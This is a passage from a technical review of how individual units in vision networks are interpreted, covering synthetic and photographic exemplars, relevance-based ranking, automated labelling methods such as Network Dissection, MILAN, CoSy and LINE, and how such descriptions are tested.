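| Nine strong and nine weak | 23 | 91 | 72 |
| One strong | 23 | 73 | 64 |

Without reference images, participants scored close to chance, so both kinds of image helped. Photographs helped more in every condition. In the smaller experiment, participants with photographs were also more confident when they were right, and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

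The size of the advantage is less certain. With nine strong and nine weak images, the score for synthetic images was 82 per cent in one experiment and 72 per cent in the other, while the score for photographs hardly changed. The margin of error is 4 points in each case, so the 10-point difference looks too large to be chance. The advantage of photographs could therefore be about 10 to 20 points.

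The result held across most layers of the network. Participants with experience of such networks did no better than those without. Participants did only slightly better on channels that the researchers had picked for their clear synthetic images than on random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. They disagreed about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and a few found them exhausting.

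The test may favour photographs, because the pictures to be judged were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the explanations are meant to show how units behave on natural images. This is a good answer if the researcher wants to explain decisions about photographs. But if the collection lacks the unit's preferred input, a synthetic image might reveal something that no photograph in the collection could.

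Synthetic images had no clear advantage in a harder test either, in which Zimmermann, Borowski and their co-authors used partly covered photographs. Participants were right 68 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 66 to 67 per cent of the time with the alternatives, which included photographs.

These experiments all used GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks of different ages and sizes, using a similar task and more than 120,000 responses. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the most recent appeared to be harder. Neither a larger network nor more training data helped. The study tested individual units in networks available by 2023, so it can't show whether later networks, or other ways of dividing a network into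 parts, are easier to understand.

### When a synthetic image shows the wrong thing

Synthetic images look unlike photographs, and a network may process them differently. Suppose a unit detects dogs in photographs, but another part of the network recognises synthetic images and makes the unit respond to spirals in them instead. Gradient ascent would then produce a spiral, although the unit never responds to spirals in photographs.

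Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built circuits that work this way and made synthetic images show arbitrary patterns unrelated to the unit's behaviour on natural pictures. A company that wanted to hide what its network detects could do the same. Geirhos and colleagues also found that networks nobody had tampered with process synthetic images very differently from photographs. They proved that synthetic images can be guaranteed to describe a unit correctly only for a very narrow class of functions, which does not include neural networks in general.

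The tampered networks show that a synthetic image can be entirely wrong, but they don't show that this is common. Ordinary networks process synthetic images and photographs differently, which is a warning sign, though a unit may still respond to the same feature in both. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments predicted units' responses to photographs far better with synthetic images than without them, so the images must contain some correct information about how units respond to photographs. A sensible use of synthetic images is to suggest what to look for in photographs, especially when the collection of photographs is small.

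### Ranking photographs by contribution

Strong activation does not mean that the network made much use of the unit. For a researcher who selected the unit because it contributed to a decision, the most useful exemplars may be other pictures in which it contributed. Achtibat and colleagues call their method for finding them relevance maximisation. It replaces the unit's activation with its relevance, the share of a chosen output that layer-wise relevance propagation assigns to it:

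$$T_{\text{act}}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x) \qquad\text{becomes}\qquad T_{\text{rel}}(x) = \sum_i R_i(x\,|\,\theta)$$

The sums run over the channel's positions, and $\theta$ specifies which output to explain, for example the score for "dog". Either formula can use a maximum over positions instead of the sum. Each picture requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. Ranking 50,000 photographs for all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 took 21 minutes on a single graphics card.

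Ranking images by a unit's activation and by its relevance can give different results because the unit's effect depends on what else is active. Suppose that units A and B feed a later unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(A - B)$. For one image, A is 10 and B is 12, so the later unit is inactive and A receives no relevance through it. For another, A is 4 and B is 1, so the later unit outputs 3. If its relevance is also 3, A receives $4/3 \times 3 = 4$. The first image ranks higher for A by activation, although A contributed to the later unit's output only for the second.

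Achtibat and colleagues averaged the activation of one channel in a middle-to-late layer of VGG-16 over each ImageNet class. Eight of the ten highest classes were vehicles, such as ambulances and minibuses, and the other two were bananas and artichokes. When the classes were ranked by relevance instead, the top three were alligator, limousine and crocodile. On the alligator picture with the highest relevance, the channel was the second most relevant in its layer, with 5.1 per cent of the total. On the ambulance picture that activated it most, it ranked only 27th, with 0.8 per cent.

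The researchers conclude that the network uses the channel's response to coarse patterns mainly to recognise reptile scales, not fruit and vegetables. The artichokes are still valid exemplars because they activate the channel strongly, and a description that omits them would wrongly predict its response to other artichokes. Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both sets of exemplars.

They also argue that relevance gives more robust exemplars, because it depends less on the choice between sum and maximum. For the tie and maritime channels, both relevance rankings selected images with the same theme. However, a stable ranking can still leave out part of what the unit responds to. Relevance also depends on the rules for passing it backwards, so different rules could select different images.

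### Conditional relevance maps

Relevance can also show where in a picture a particular channel contributed. To separate one channel $c$ from the others that an ordinary heatmap adds together, Achtibat and colleagues pass the relevance of the chosen class back as far as that channel's layer, set it to zero for all the other channels, and then continue to the pixels:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x\,|\,\theta) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_{jc}\,R_j(x\,|\,\theta)$$

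The symbols mean the same as in layer-wise relevance propagation, and $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to channel $c$ and 0 otherwise. The result is a conditional relevance map. A researcher can keep several channels of one layer or set conditions in several layers, for example to follow only the relevance that passes through both a head channel and an eye channel in a lower layer.

Separate maps for each channel can show how much each one mattered when the combined heatmap is misleading. In a photograph of a dog, the combined heatmap was brightest around the eye, but the fur channel had contributed more in total because its credit was spread over many more pixels. For example, if the fur channel has a credit of 10 spread over 1,000 pixels and the eye channel has 4 spread over 40, each fur pixel gets 0.01 and each eye pixel gets 0.1, so the eye looks ten times brighter.

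The same calculation can start from the channel's own activations instead of a class score. The map then shows what activated the channel, whether or not it affected the decision. This is the version to use for cropping and masking exemplars chosen by activation.

### One unit, several sets of exemplars

A unit's relevance depends on the output, so the unit can have a different set of exemplars for each class. The researcher computes the unit's relevance to "strawberry" on every picture and keeps the pictures where it is highest, then does the same for "ambulance". This needs no labels, because the network can compute a score for any class on any picture.

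One VGG-16 channel was most relevant to the classes strawberry, ambulance and hen. Its exemplars showed red berries, red stripes on vehicles and the red skin on a hen's head, so it is easy to see that the common feature is the colour red. Another channel was most relevant to thimbles, chain mail and limpkins (speckled wading birds), which share a regular pattern of dots. When a single panel shows exemplars from many classes, the variety of objects can hide the common feature.

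Separate sets also show whether the network uses a unit in a way its designers would accept. For example, the channel that supported the label "safe" by responding to a watermark had its highest activations on thin white lines, such as whiskers and spiders' webs, while its highest relevance was mostly on written characters. A class-by-class search found that similar watermarks also supported the labels "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener". But the network also used the channel to recognise real spiders' webs, so removing it to stop the network from using watermarks could harm recognition of other classes.

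Some sets of exemplars have no clear theme. Achtibat and colleagues show a picture of a koala for which several of the five most relevant channels pointed to the face, but the exemplars did not make clear whether those channels were responding to the fur, the eye or both.

### Testing the explanations on people

For their test with the black border, Achtibat and colleagues recruited 125 participants online. Each participant was given a single type of explanation and judged seven pictures from each of two networks. The first network was trained on data where the border appeared only on pictures from 30 classes, so it learned to treat the border as evidence. The second was trained with the border on every picture, which made the border useless for telling classes apart. Cropping out the border lowered the first network's score for the class by 31.2 per cent on average, and the second's by 0.3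 per cent.

The four comparison groups saw ordinary heatmaps, including one from SHAP, which estimates the effect of each patch of a picture by hiding patches in different combinations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and participants' own ratings as a percentage of the maximum.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 51.7 | 77.0 | 70.7 |
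| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 56.6 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| SHAP | 58.3 | 74.2 | 67.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7 | 70.5 | 64.9 |
| Conditional maps with exemplars | 80.9 | 76.1 | 64.1 |

The group with conditional maps and exemplars was by far the most accurate, but it rated its explanations the least clear. People's opinion of an explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether it works.

The study supports the package as a whole but can't show which part helped. For each of the four most relevant channels, participants saw a conditional map, a masked version of the picture, exemplars, and a short label. A program had suggested the labels, and the researchers had edited some of them. A label that mentioned a border or frame could have revealed the answer without any exemplars. Participants also already knew which flaw to look for, which makes the task easier than finding an unknown one.

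No group saw exemplars chosen by activation, so the study doesn't show that ranking by relevance works better for people. To test that, researchers would have to give two groups the same maps and labels, but choose the exemplars by relevance for one group and by activation for the other.

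## How is a unit's behaviour put into words and tested?

Readers must work out for themselves what the pictures in a panel of exemplars have in common. That is manageable for a few units, but a single layer can have hundreds, and two readers may describe the same panel differently. Programs can now write the descriptions. Early ones chose single words from a fixed list, and more recent ones write free text. A description implies how the unit should respond to any picture, including those not used to write it, so testing it is a separate task.

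### Matching a unit to labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared each unit's activation map with regions that already had labels. Their probing dataset, Broden, has labels for 584 kinds of object, 234 parts of objects, 11 colours and several hundred scenes, textures and materials, mostly pixel by pixel. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every picture through the network and record the channel's activation at every position. Set a threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent of these values exceed. For a map of 14 by 14 positions, that is about one position per picture on average.
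2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels above the threshold.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are either marked or labelled.
4. Give the unit the concept with the highest result, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

The result of step 3 is the intersection over union (IoU) for unit $k$ and concept $c$:

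$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the set of marked pixels in picture $x$ and $L_c(x)$ the set of labelled ones.

In an invented example, a unit marks 10,000 pixels across the dataset, and 16,000 pixels have the label "wheel". If 6,000 pixels belong to both groups, the union is 10,000 + 16,000 − 6,000 = 20,000 pixels, and the IoU is 0.30. The label "car" covers 90,000 pixels, of which the unit marks 8,000, so the union is 92,000 pixels and the IoU is 0.09. The unit therefore gets the label "wheel", although more of its marked pixels lie on cars, because the union for "car" includes the 82,000 car pixels that the unit left unmarked.

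Some labels could fit by chance, because there are over a thousand concepts to choose from. To check this, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random mixtures of those units. The number of different concepts that matched fell by 80 per cent, so chance can't explain most of the labels.

They also asked people whether each label described the highlighted parts of 15 pictures. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 per cent of the program's labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early units detect, and the program can only use labels from that list. For example, it labelled one unit "crosswalk" that a person had labelled "horizontal lines".

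### An airplane unit with an IoU of 9 per cent

In their 2020 study, which also identified the ski-resort units, Bau and colleagues replaced the human labels with a segmentation model, a network that outlines objects in pictures. They also raised the share of marked positions to 1 per cent. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 matched "airplane" best, with an IoU of 9.0 per cent. The network had learned to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars, but "airplane" was never one of its labels.

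The unit was then tested as an airplane detector on ImageNet, with a photograph counted as an airplane if the unit's highest activation exceeded 23.4. Its balanced accuracy was 85.6 per cent. Balanced accuracy averages the share of airplane pictures correctly accepted and the share of other pictures correctly rejected, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

Both figures can be right because IoU is measured over pixels and accuracy over whole pictures. If an airplane covers 1,000 pixels and the unit marks 150, of which 90 are on the airplane, the IoU is 90/1,060, or 8.5 per cent. The unit has still responded to the airplane, and a test that uses only its highest activation can count the picture as correct.

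The threshold also limits the IoU, because it marks 1 per cent of all positions whatever the unit detects. If airplanes covered only 0.1 per cent of the pixels, a unit that marked all of them would have an IoU of at most 10 per cent. A low IoU can therefore mean that the label is wrong, that the concept is rare, or that the unit responds to only one part of the concept.

The accuracy figure can also mislead, because only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. A set of 50,000 photographs, 50 from each class, would contain just 100 airplanes. If the unit were right 85.6 per cent of the time on both airplanes and other pictures, it would exceed the threshold on about 86 of the airplanes and about 7,200 of the other pictures. So airplanes tend to activate unit 150 strongly, but a strong activation would be poor evidence that a picture contains an airplane.

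### Logical combinations

A single word can't describe a unit that responds to two unrelated things. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) allowed labels to combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and kept the IoU as the score. If 3,000 of the wheel unit's remaining marked pixels lie on clocks, and clocks cover 5,000 pixels in all, "wheel OR clock" has an overlap of 9,000 and a union of 22,000, which raises the IoU from 0.30 to 0.41.

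Adding concepts to a unit's description can raise its IoU without making the description much better. An extra OR term increases the IoU whenever the ratio of newly matched pixels to newly mismatched ones is higher than the current IoU. For a unit with an IoU of 0.05, one newly matched pixel for every 19 mismatched ones is enough. A long formula may therefore include concepts that have little to do with the unit.

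The number of possible formulas is also very large. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) estimates that a full search would take $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations in the settings that Mu and Andreas considered. The usual shortcut, beam search, keeps a few of the best short formulas and extends only those, so it can miss a good combination whose parts score poorly alone. La Rosa and Gilpin propose a method guaranteed to find the highest-scoring formula, but that formula is still limited by the concepts available and the threshold used.

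*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) loosens the limit on which concepts can be used by having a model outline whatever concepts the user lists in the images. The user can inspect the resulting formulas, add or remove concepts and run the analysis again. Errors in the outlines are a new source of wrong labels.

### Captions, image-text models and agents

MILAN, a method from Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, writes free text. It can describe relations that a list of concepts misses, such as a unit that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. For training, the researchers took about 20,000 units from seven networks and had three people describe the highlighted regions in each unit's exemplars. To label a new unit, MILAN takes its 15 strongest exemplars $E$ and looks for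 the description $d$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first term is high if people would be likely to describe these exemplars that way. Subtracting the second term, weighted by $\lambda = 0.2$, favours descriptions that people seldom use for other units. For example, "animals" might have a probability of 0.2 for these exemplars and 0.1 for units in general, while "floppy ears" might have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001. With natural logarithms, the scores are −1.15 for "animals" and −0.92 for "floppy ears", so the more specific description scores higher.

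MILAN's descriptions of units from an AlexNet it had not seen in training scored 0.38 for agreement with human descriptions, measured by BERTScore, a text similarity metric. Network Dissection scored 0.24 and the logical formulas 0.01. Some of MILAN's descriptions were wrong, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes. Others were vague ("similar color patterns") or described the background. Its description of a unit that responded to dogs' faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

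CLIP-Dissect (2023) needs neither labelled regions nor human captions. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to find which words from a supplied list best fit the pictures that activate a unit. The list is easy to change, but it has to contain the right word, and CLIP has to match that word to pictures correctly. Because CLIP compares whole pictures, a word for the background may fit as well as a word for the feature that activates the unit. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, note that CLIP-Dissect, their earlier method, uses only the 100 most activating pictures.

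All these methods work from a fixed set of pictures. MAIA (2024) is an agent, a language model that can also process images and choose which tools to use. According to Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, its tools select exemplars and generate and edit pictures. The agent can therefore test whether a unit detects wheels by requesting a picture of a bicycle, or of a car with its wheels hidden, and revise its description based on the activations. Zaigrajew and colleagues object that such systems are complex and hard to interpret. They are promoting a simpler rival method, but their concern is reasonable because an agent may never try the picture that would disprove its description.

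### Why the exemplars cannot test the description

Agreement with human descriptions is a limited test when people have described the same most activating pictures. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) point out in *CoSy* that this agreement measures how well the text fits those pictures, not how well it describes the unit.

As with the filter for red regions, exemplars can't show that a description is too broad. If a unit detects dogs, "animal" is true of all 15 exemplars. But in a set of 1,000 other photographs that includes 50 of dogs and 250 of other animals, "animal" predicts a high activation for 300, and only the 50 photographs of dogs produce one.

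The label "Labrador" might also fit every exemplar, and we would need pictures of other breeds, such as poodles or terriers, to show that it is too narrow. A full test therefore needs pictures chosen without regard to the unit's activation, including many on which the unit should be inactive.

### Predicting activations from the description

One such test is simulation, which researchers first applied to units in language models. A simulator receives only the description and a set of unseen pictures, and predicts how strongly the unit will respond to each. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations:

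$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \hat{s}(x)\,\hat{a}(x)$$

where $N$ is the number of pictures, and $\hat{s}$ and $\hat{a}$ are the predicted and real activations, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The wheel unit in the earlier worked example responded strongly to the three of its five pictures that had visible wheels. If a simulator predicts 1 for pictures that fit a description and 0 for the others, "wheel" scores almost exactly 1, "car" 0.16 and "red" −0.15.

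For vision networks, Oikarinen and Weng used SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, as the simulator, estimating the probability that each picture contains the described concept. They argue that the simulator should not be the model that wrote the description, because the same error could then affect both steps and the description could still score well. On 10,000 ImageNet pictures and the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, the average correlation between simulated and actual activations was 0.187 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.124 for Network Dissection and 0.092 for MILAN. MILAN's descriptions had matched human descriptions of exemplars better than Network Dissection's did, though on other networks, so such a match may be a poor guide to how well a description predicts activations.

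These scores are low, but only partly because the descriptions are wrong. The simulator can also make errors, and a concept tied to one ImageNet class appears in only about ten of 10,000 pictures, so a few errors can change the correlation a lot. A one-word description such as "wheel" also can't predict which wheels the unit will respond to more strongly. Oikarinen and Weng mainly blame the methods' focus on the strongest activations.

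They also tested whether the descriptions capture what matters to the network's output. They replaced a unit's real activations with simulated ones and measured how much the network's error on each picture changed. A score of 1 means the replacement made no difference, and 0 means it did no better than using the unit's average activation. The three methods scored between 0.014 and 0.022. The descriptions therefore give almost no information about a unit's effect on the output, which limits their use to a researcher who selected the unit because it contributed to a decision.

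### Generating pictures from the description

Random photographs may contain few examples of a rare concept. Kopf and colleagues therefore use an image generator to make pictures from the description, and compare the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary control photographs. If $A_1$ is the set of activations on the generated pictures and $A_0$ the set on the controls, their main score is

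$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}\sum_{a \in A_0}\sum_{b \in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a < b]$$

The AUC is the share of all pairs of a generated picture and a control in which the generated picture activates the unit more. If the activations are 5 and 3 on two generated pictures and 4, 1 and 0 on three controls, the generated picture has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A second score, the mean activation difference (MAD), takes the average activation on the generated pictures, subtracts the average on the controls, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the control activations.

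Kopf and colleagues checked CoSy on output units, whose correct descriptions are the class names. In a ResNet-18, correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 and random names 0.47. The units also responded similarly to real and generated pictures of the same class, which makes generated pictures safer to use than images optimised pixel by pixel. When Kopf and colleagues compared existing methods, descriptions were generally less accurate for earlier layers than for later ones.

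CoSy is better at detecting wrong descriptions than incomplete ones. Generated Labradors would activate a dog detector strongly, so "Labrador" could score close to 1 as its description. Image generators also tend to show objects with the things that usually appear beside them. If most pictures generated from "wheel" include a car, "wheel" will score well for a unit that detects cars. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that neither AUC nor MAD passes all the sanity checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

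### LINE

Zaigrajew and colleagues use generated pictures to find a description as well as to test it. LINE needs to see only the unit's activations, not the network's weights or gradients. It works as follows:

1. It measures the unit's average activation on 50 photographs from each ImageNet class, then starts a scoreboard with the five highest-scoring class names and five random ones.
2. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept.
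3. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, makes five pictures of the concept, and their average activation becomes its score.
4. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a summary of the top three concepts. LINE scores the summary too and returns whichever concept has the highest score.

For one unit, the scoreboard began with names such as "pool table" and "dumbbell". The language model eventually proposed "weightlifting", which activated the unit more. The model's summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower.

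The researchers compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect. INVERT builds logical combinations of concepts, choosing them by how well the unit separates pictures that fit them from the rest. In Describe-and-Dissect, one model captions crops of the exemplars and a language model summarises the captions. The table gives averages over six networks, with 100 units from each. The last column is the correlation between a unit's activations on real pictures and SigLIP's measure of how well each picture matches the description.

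| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

LINE clearly leads on AUC and MAD, the two CoSy scores, but CoSy gives high scores to almost exactly what LINE searches for, a phrase whose generated pictures activate the unit. LINE and CoSy also used the same image generator. When the researchers switched LINE to a different generator, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods, so the shared generator explains only part of the lead.

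LINE's advantage is much less secure on the correlations, which use no generated pictures. The correlations are all tiny. They are also far below Oikarinen and Weng's, probably because the two studies turn SigLIP's output into predictions differently, so only comparisons within a study are safe. On the four convolutional networks, Describe-and-Dissect averaged 0.058 and LINE 0.056. LINE's overall lead over Describe-and-Dissect comes from the two transformers, where a software bug affected Describe-and-Dissect's results. The bug doesn't affect LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect and INVERT.

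The winning description came from the language model for 25 per cent of units on average, and from the ImageNet class names for the other 75 per cent. When the search was extended to 20 rounds, gains were rapid up to about the fifth round, steady up to the fifteenth and small after that.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also edited real photographs to remove the described object. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activation almost to zero. This tests the description on a picture that should not activate the unit. However, the editing sometimes left the object in place or added flaws to the picture.

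LINE's search can also miss concepts. For a unit that seemed to respond to graduation clothes, none of the initial class names was close enough to lead the language model to that concept. If a unit responds to several unrelated things, LINE may keep refining one and never explore the others. LINE also depends on models that perform well on the kind of image being studied, which is a problem for medical scans and satellite pictures.

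### Does every unit have a function to describe?

A program that describes every unit will also describe units that don't respond to anything in particular. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that some units are redundant and that describing them misleads people about how the network makes decisions. Their method, SIEVE, first divides a unit's 99th-percentile activation by its median activation and excludes the unit unless the ratio is above 10.

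For the remaining units, SIEVE takes the 20 most activating pictures, crops them to the active region and groups similar crops. CLIP picks the two best-fitting concepts for each group, so a unit can have several descriptions. An image generator then makes pictures of each concept. The activation rate is the share of these generated pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of the original photographs did. For one unit, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26, although both concepts came from the unit's own most activating pictures.

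In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, SIEVE's mean activation rate was 86.3 per cent, compared with 57.9 per cent for CLIP-Dissect, 51.5 for Describe-and-Dissect and 45 to 46 for MILAN and Network Dissection. Ji and colleagues describe SIEVE's rate as about 1.5 times the best earlier result.

The comparison makes SIEVE look better than it is, because SIEVE discards every description with a below-average rate and then recalculates the mean. If four descriptions have rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, discarding the lower two raises the mean from 0.55 to 0.85 without improving any description. Without this verification step, SIEVE's rate was 72.9 per cent, which is fairer to compare with 57.9, though SIEVE had already set aside the units without a sharp peak. On output units, where the correct names are known, SIEVE and CLIP-Dissect had similarity scores of 0.791 and 0.787 when they chose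 from the same words.

Discarding doubtful descriptions still helps readers who would rather have no description than a wrong one. But the activation rate doesn't count the discarded descriptions, and like CoSy, it can't detect what a description leaves out. The check also works less well when the generator's pictures look different from the network's usual input. For a network trained on satellite images, SIEVE's rate fell to 75.5 per cent and CLIP-Dissect's to 43.2 per cent.

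The ratio test may also reject units that have a function. For example, a unit might have an activation of about 5 on every outdoor picture and 0.5 on every indoor one. If most pictures are outdoor scenes, its median is about 5 and its 99th percentile perhaps 6, a ratio of only 1.2. SIEVE would reject this unit even though its activation separates indoor from outdoor scenes perfectly.

### Units in a vision-language model

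In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) applied explanation and simulation to LLaVA 1.5, one of the two models in the HONES tests. They recorded 352,256 units, again from the language model, on 23,000 pictures with text, and sorted the units by whether their strongest responses were to picture patches, words, both or neither.

GPT-4o wrote the descriptions from five strongly activating examples per unit, in which only the active patches were clearly visible. For one unit, the unaltered pictures led to the description "things related to indoor settings or rooms", while the altered ones led to "things related to lamps". A segmentation model then simulated the unit's responses to a new picture by outlining whatever fitted the description. Patches inside the outline counted as 1 and those outside as 0, and the score was the correlation between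 these values and the unit's real activations.

Descriptions based on the examples that most activated each unit scored an average of 0.160 for visual units, 0.240 for text units and 0.235 for units that respond to both. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions from random examples instead, the average scores were 0.140, 0.149 and 0.175. Using the most activating examples therefore improved the descriptions of visual units very little.

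The test pictures also came from each unit's 20 most activating samples. They include many inactive patches, so the test can show whether a description picks out the right part of a picture, but it can't show whether the unit stays inactive on other pictures that fit the description.

Xu and colleagues also removed units that rarely responded strongly to either patches or words. Removing these units, 14.6 per cent of the total, lowered accuracy on 1,000 questions from 65.6 to 58.9 per cent, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 54.3 per cent. The weakly responding units mattered less than average, but some still contributed to the network's accuracy, even though a search for strong activations would find little to describe in them.

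## Do a unit's strongest responses represent the rest of its behaviour?

Most methods for describing a unit start from the 15 to 100 photographs that activate it most. A panel of 15 rules out more descriptions than a single photograph does, but all 15 come from the top end of the unit's activation range. They make up 0.03 per cent of a probing dataset of 50,000 photographs. If the unit also responds to something else at a lower level, the panel won't show it.

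Suppose a unit's activation is about 9 on pictures of skiing, 3 on pictures of dogs, and almost 0 on everything else. If the dataset has 200 pictures of skiing and 5,000 of dogs, even the unit's top 100 images will all show skiing. But if the unit feeds the "husky" score through a weight of 2, it adds 6 to that score on a typical picture of a husky. A researcher who selected the unit because of this contribution would see only skiing in its top images and might wrongly conclude that the network had relied on snow in the background.

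### How much of a unit's effect comes from its strongest responses

Oikarinen and Weng measured how much a unit's strongest responses contribute to its total effect on a network. They define the impact of unit $k$ on picture $x$ by comparing the intact network with one in which the unit's activation is zero:

$$I_k(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c(x) - c_{\sim k}(x)}{\sum_{x'} c(x')} + \frac{L_{\sim k}(x) - L(x)}{\sum_{x'} L(x')}\right)$$

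Here $c(x)$ is 1 if the network classifies the picture correctly and 0 if not, $L(x)$ is its loss on the picture, and the subscript $\sim k$ marks the network without the unit. The sums run over the whole dataset. A positive impact means the unit helps.

For example, a network might classify 8 of 10 pictures correctly, with a total loss of 5. If removing a unit makes one correct answer wrong and raises the loss on that picture by 1, the unit's impact for that picture is the average of 1/8 and 1/5, or about 0.16.

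The researchers then rank the pictures by the unit's activation and calculate what share of the total impact comes from the top fraction $\beta$:

$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top } \beta} |I_k(x)|}{\sum_{x} |I_k(x)|}$$

The absolute values include pictures where the unit does harm as well as those where it helps. If every picture mattered equally, the top 10 per cent would account for 10 per cent of the impact.

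They removed each channel of a ResNet-50, one at a time, and tested the network on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The table gives the average share of impact in per cent.

| Most activating pictures | Share of all pictures | First layer | Last block | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2.7 | 13.6 | 10.2 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 12.4 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
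| 25,000 | 50 | 55.2 | 84.6 | 77.5 |

MILAN describes a unit from the 15 pictures that activate it most strongly, which account for about 0.25 per cent of the unit's impact. CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100, which account for 1.5 per cent.

The top 15 pictures account for 0.26 per cent of the impact but make up 0.03 per cent of the pictures, so each has nearly nine times the average impact. The ratio is almost eleven in the last block and less than two in the first layer. Strong responses account for little of the total because there are so few of them, but they are still a sensible place to start, especially in late layers.

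The measure may also overstate how much the weaker responses matter. It sets the unit to zero, which removes any constant part of the activation along with the part that varies. Replacing the activation with the unit's average instead would probably give the strongest responses a larger share of the measured impact. A tiny change can also reverse the network's answer on a picture where two classes are almost tied, and this counts as a large impact even if the activation had little to do with the picture's content.

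### Birds at every level, and skiing above dogs

Oikarinen and Weng divided a unit's range of responses, from zero to its maximum, into eight equal bands and plotted the classes of the pictures in each band. They show two channels from the last block of the ResNet-50. One responds to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds of bird at different levels. A description based only on its strongest responses would be too narrow, though not wrong.

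The other channel responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The earlier methods described only the snow and skiing. But the chart relies on one class label per picture, and people often photograph sled dogs in snow, so some of the weaker responses may be to snow around the dogs. We would need pictures of the same animals on grass to settle this.

Even methods that use only strong responses can give different labels to a unit that responds to several things. CLIP-Dissect labelled another channel in the same block "aquarium", while MILAN labelled it "digital signs and fire signs". Oikarinen and Weng's own method found coral reefs, fish and digital clocks, so each of the earlier labels was about half right.

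### A weighted sum of concepts

Their method, linear explanations, describes a unit by a sum that predicts its activation on any picture:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x)$$

$P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that picture $x$ contains concept $c_i$, and $w_i$ is the concept's weight. The skiing unit in the example above would be written as 9 × skiing + 3 × dog. Unlike "skiing OR dog", this predicts that skiing activates the unit three times as strongly as a dog does.

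The probabilities come either from the dataset's labels or from SigLIP, the image-text model. A program fits the weights to the unit's activations, both strong and weak, on 70 per cent of the pictures, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then builds a short description by adding one concept at a time. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if no further concept raises the correlation with the real activations by at least 0.02 on a separate set of pictures.

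Oikarinen and Weng tested the descriptions by simulation on the remaining pictures. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and real activations near the end of four networks, using the SigLIP version of the method.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Linear explanation | Concepts per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.187 | 0.377 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-18, trained on scenes | 0.221 | 0.437 | 4.3 |
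| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 0.172 | 0.349 | 1.8 |
| ViT-L/32, a larger transformer | 0.055 | 0.218 | 1.5 |

Having five concepts instead of one gives a description an advantage, but length can't explain the whole gain. The correlation also doubled on ViT-B/16, where descriptions averaged fewer than two concepts. Some of the gain comes from using related models to write and test the descriptions. When CLIP replaced SigLIP in the test, the scores on the ResNet-50 were 0.296 and 0.173. The comparison doesn't show how much the weaker responses contributed, because the new method also differs in other ways. A direct test would fit the same kind of sum to only the strongest responses and compare the two sums.

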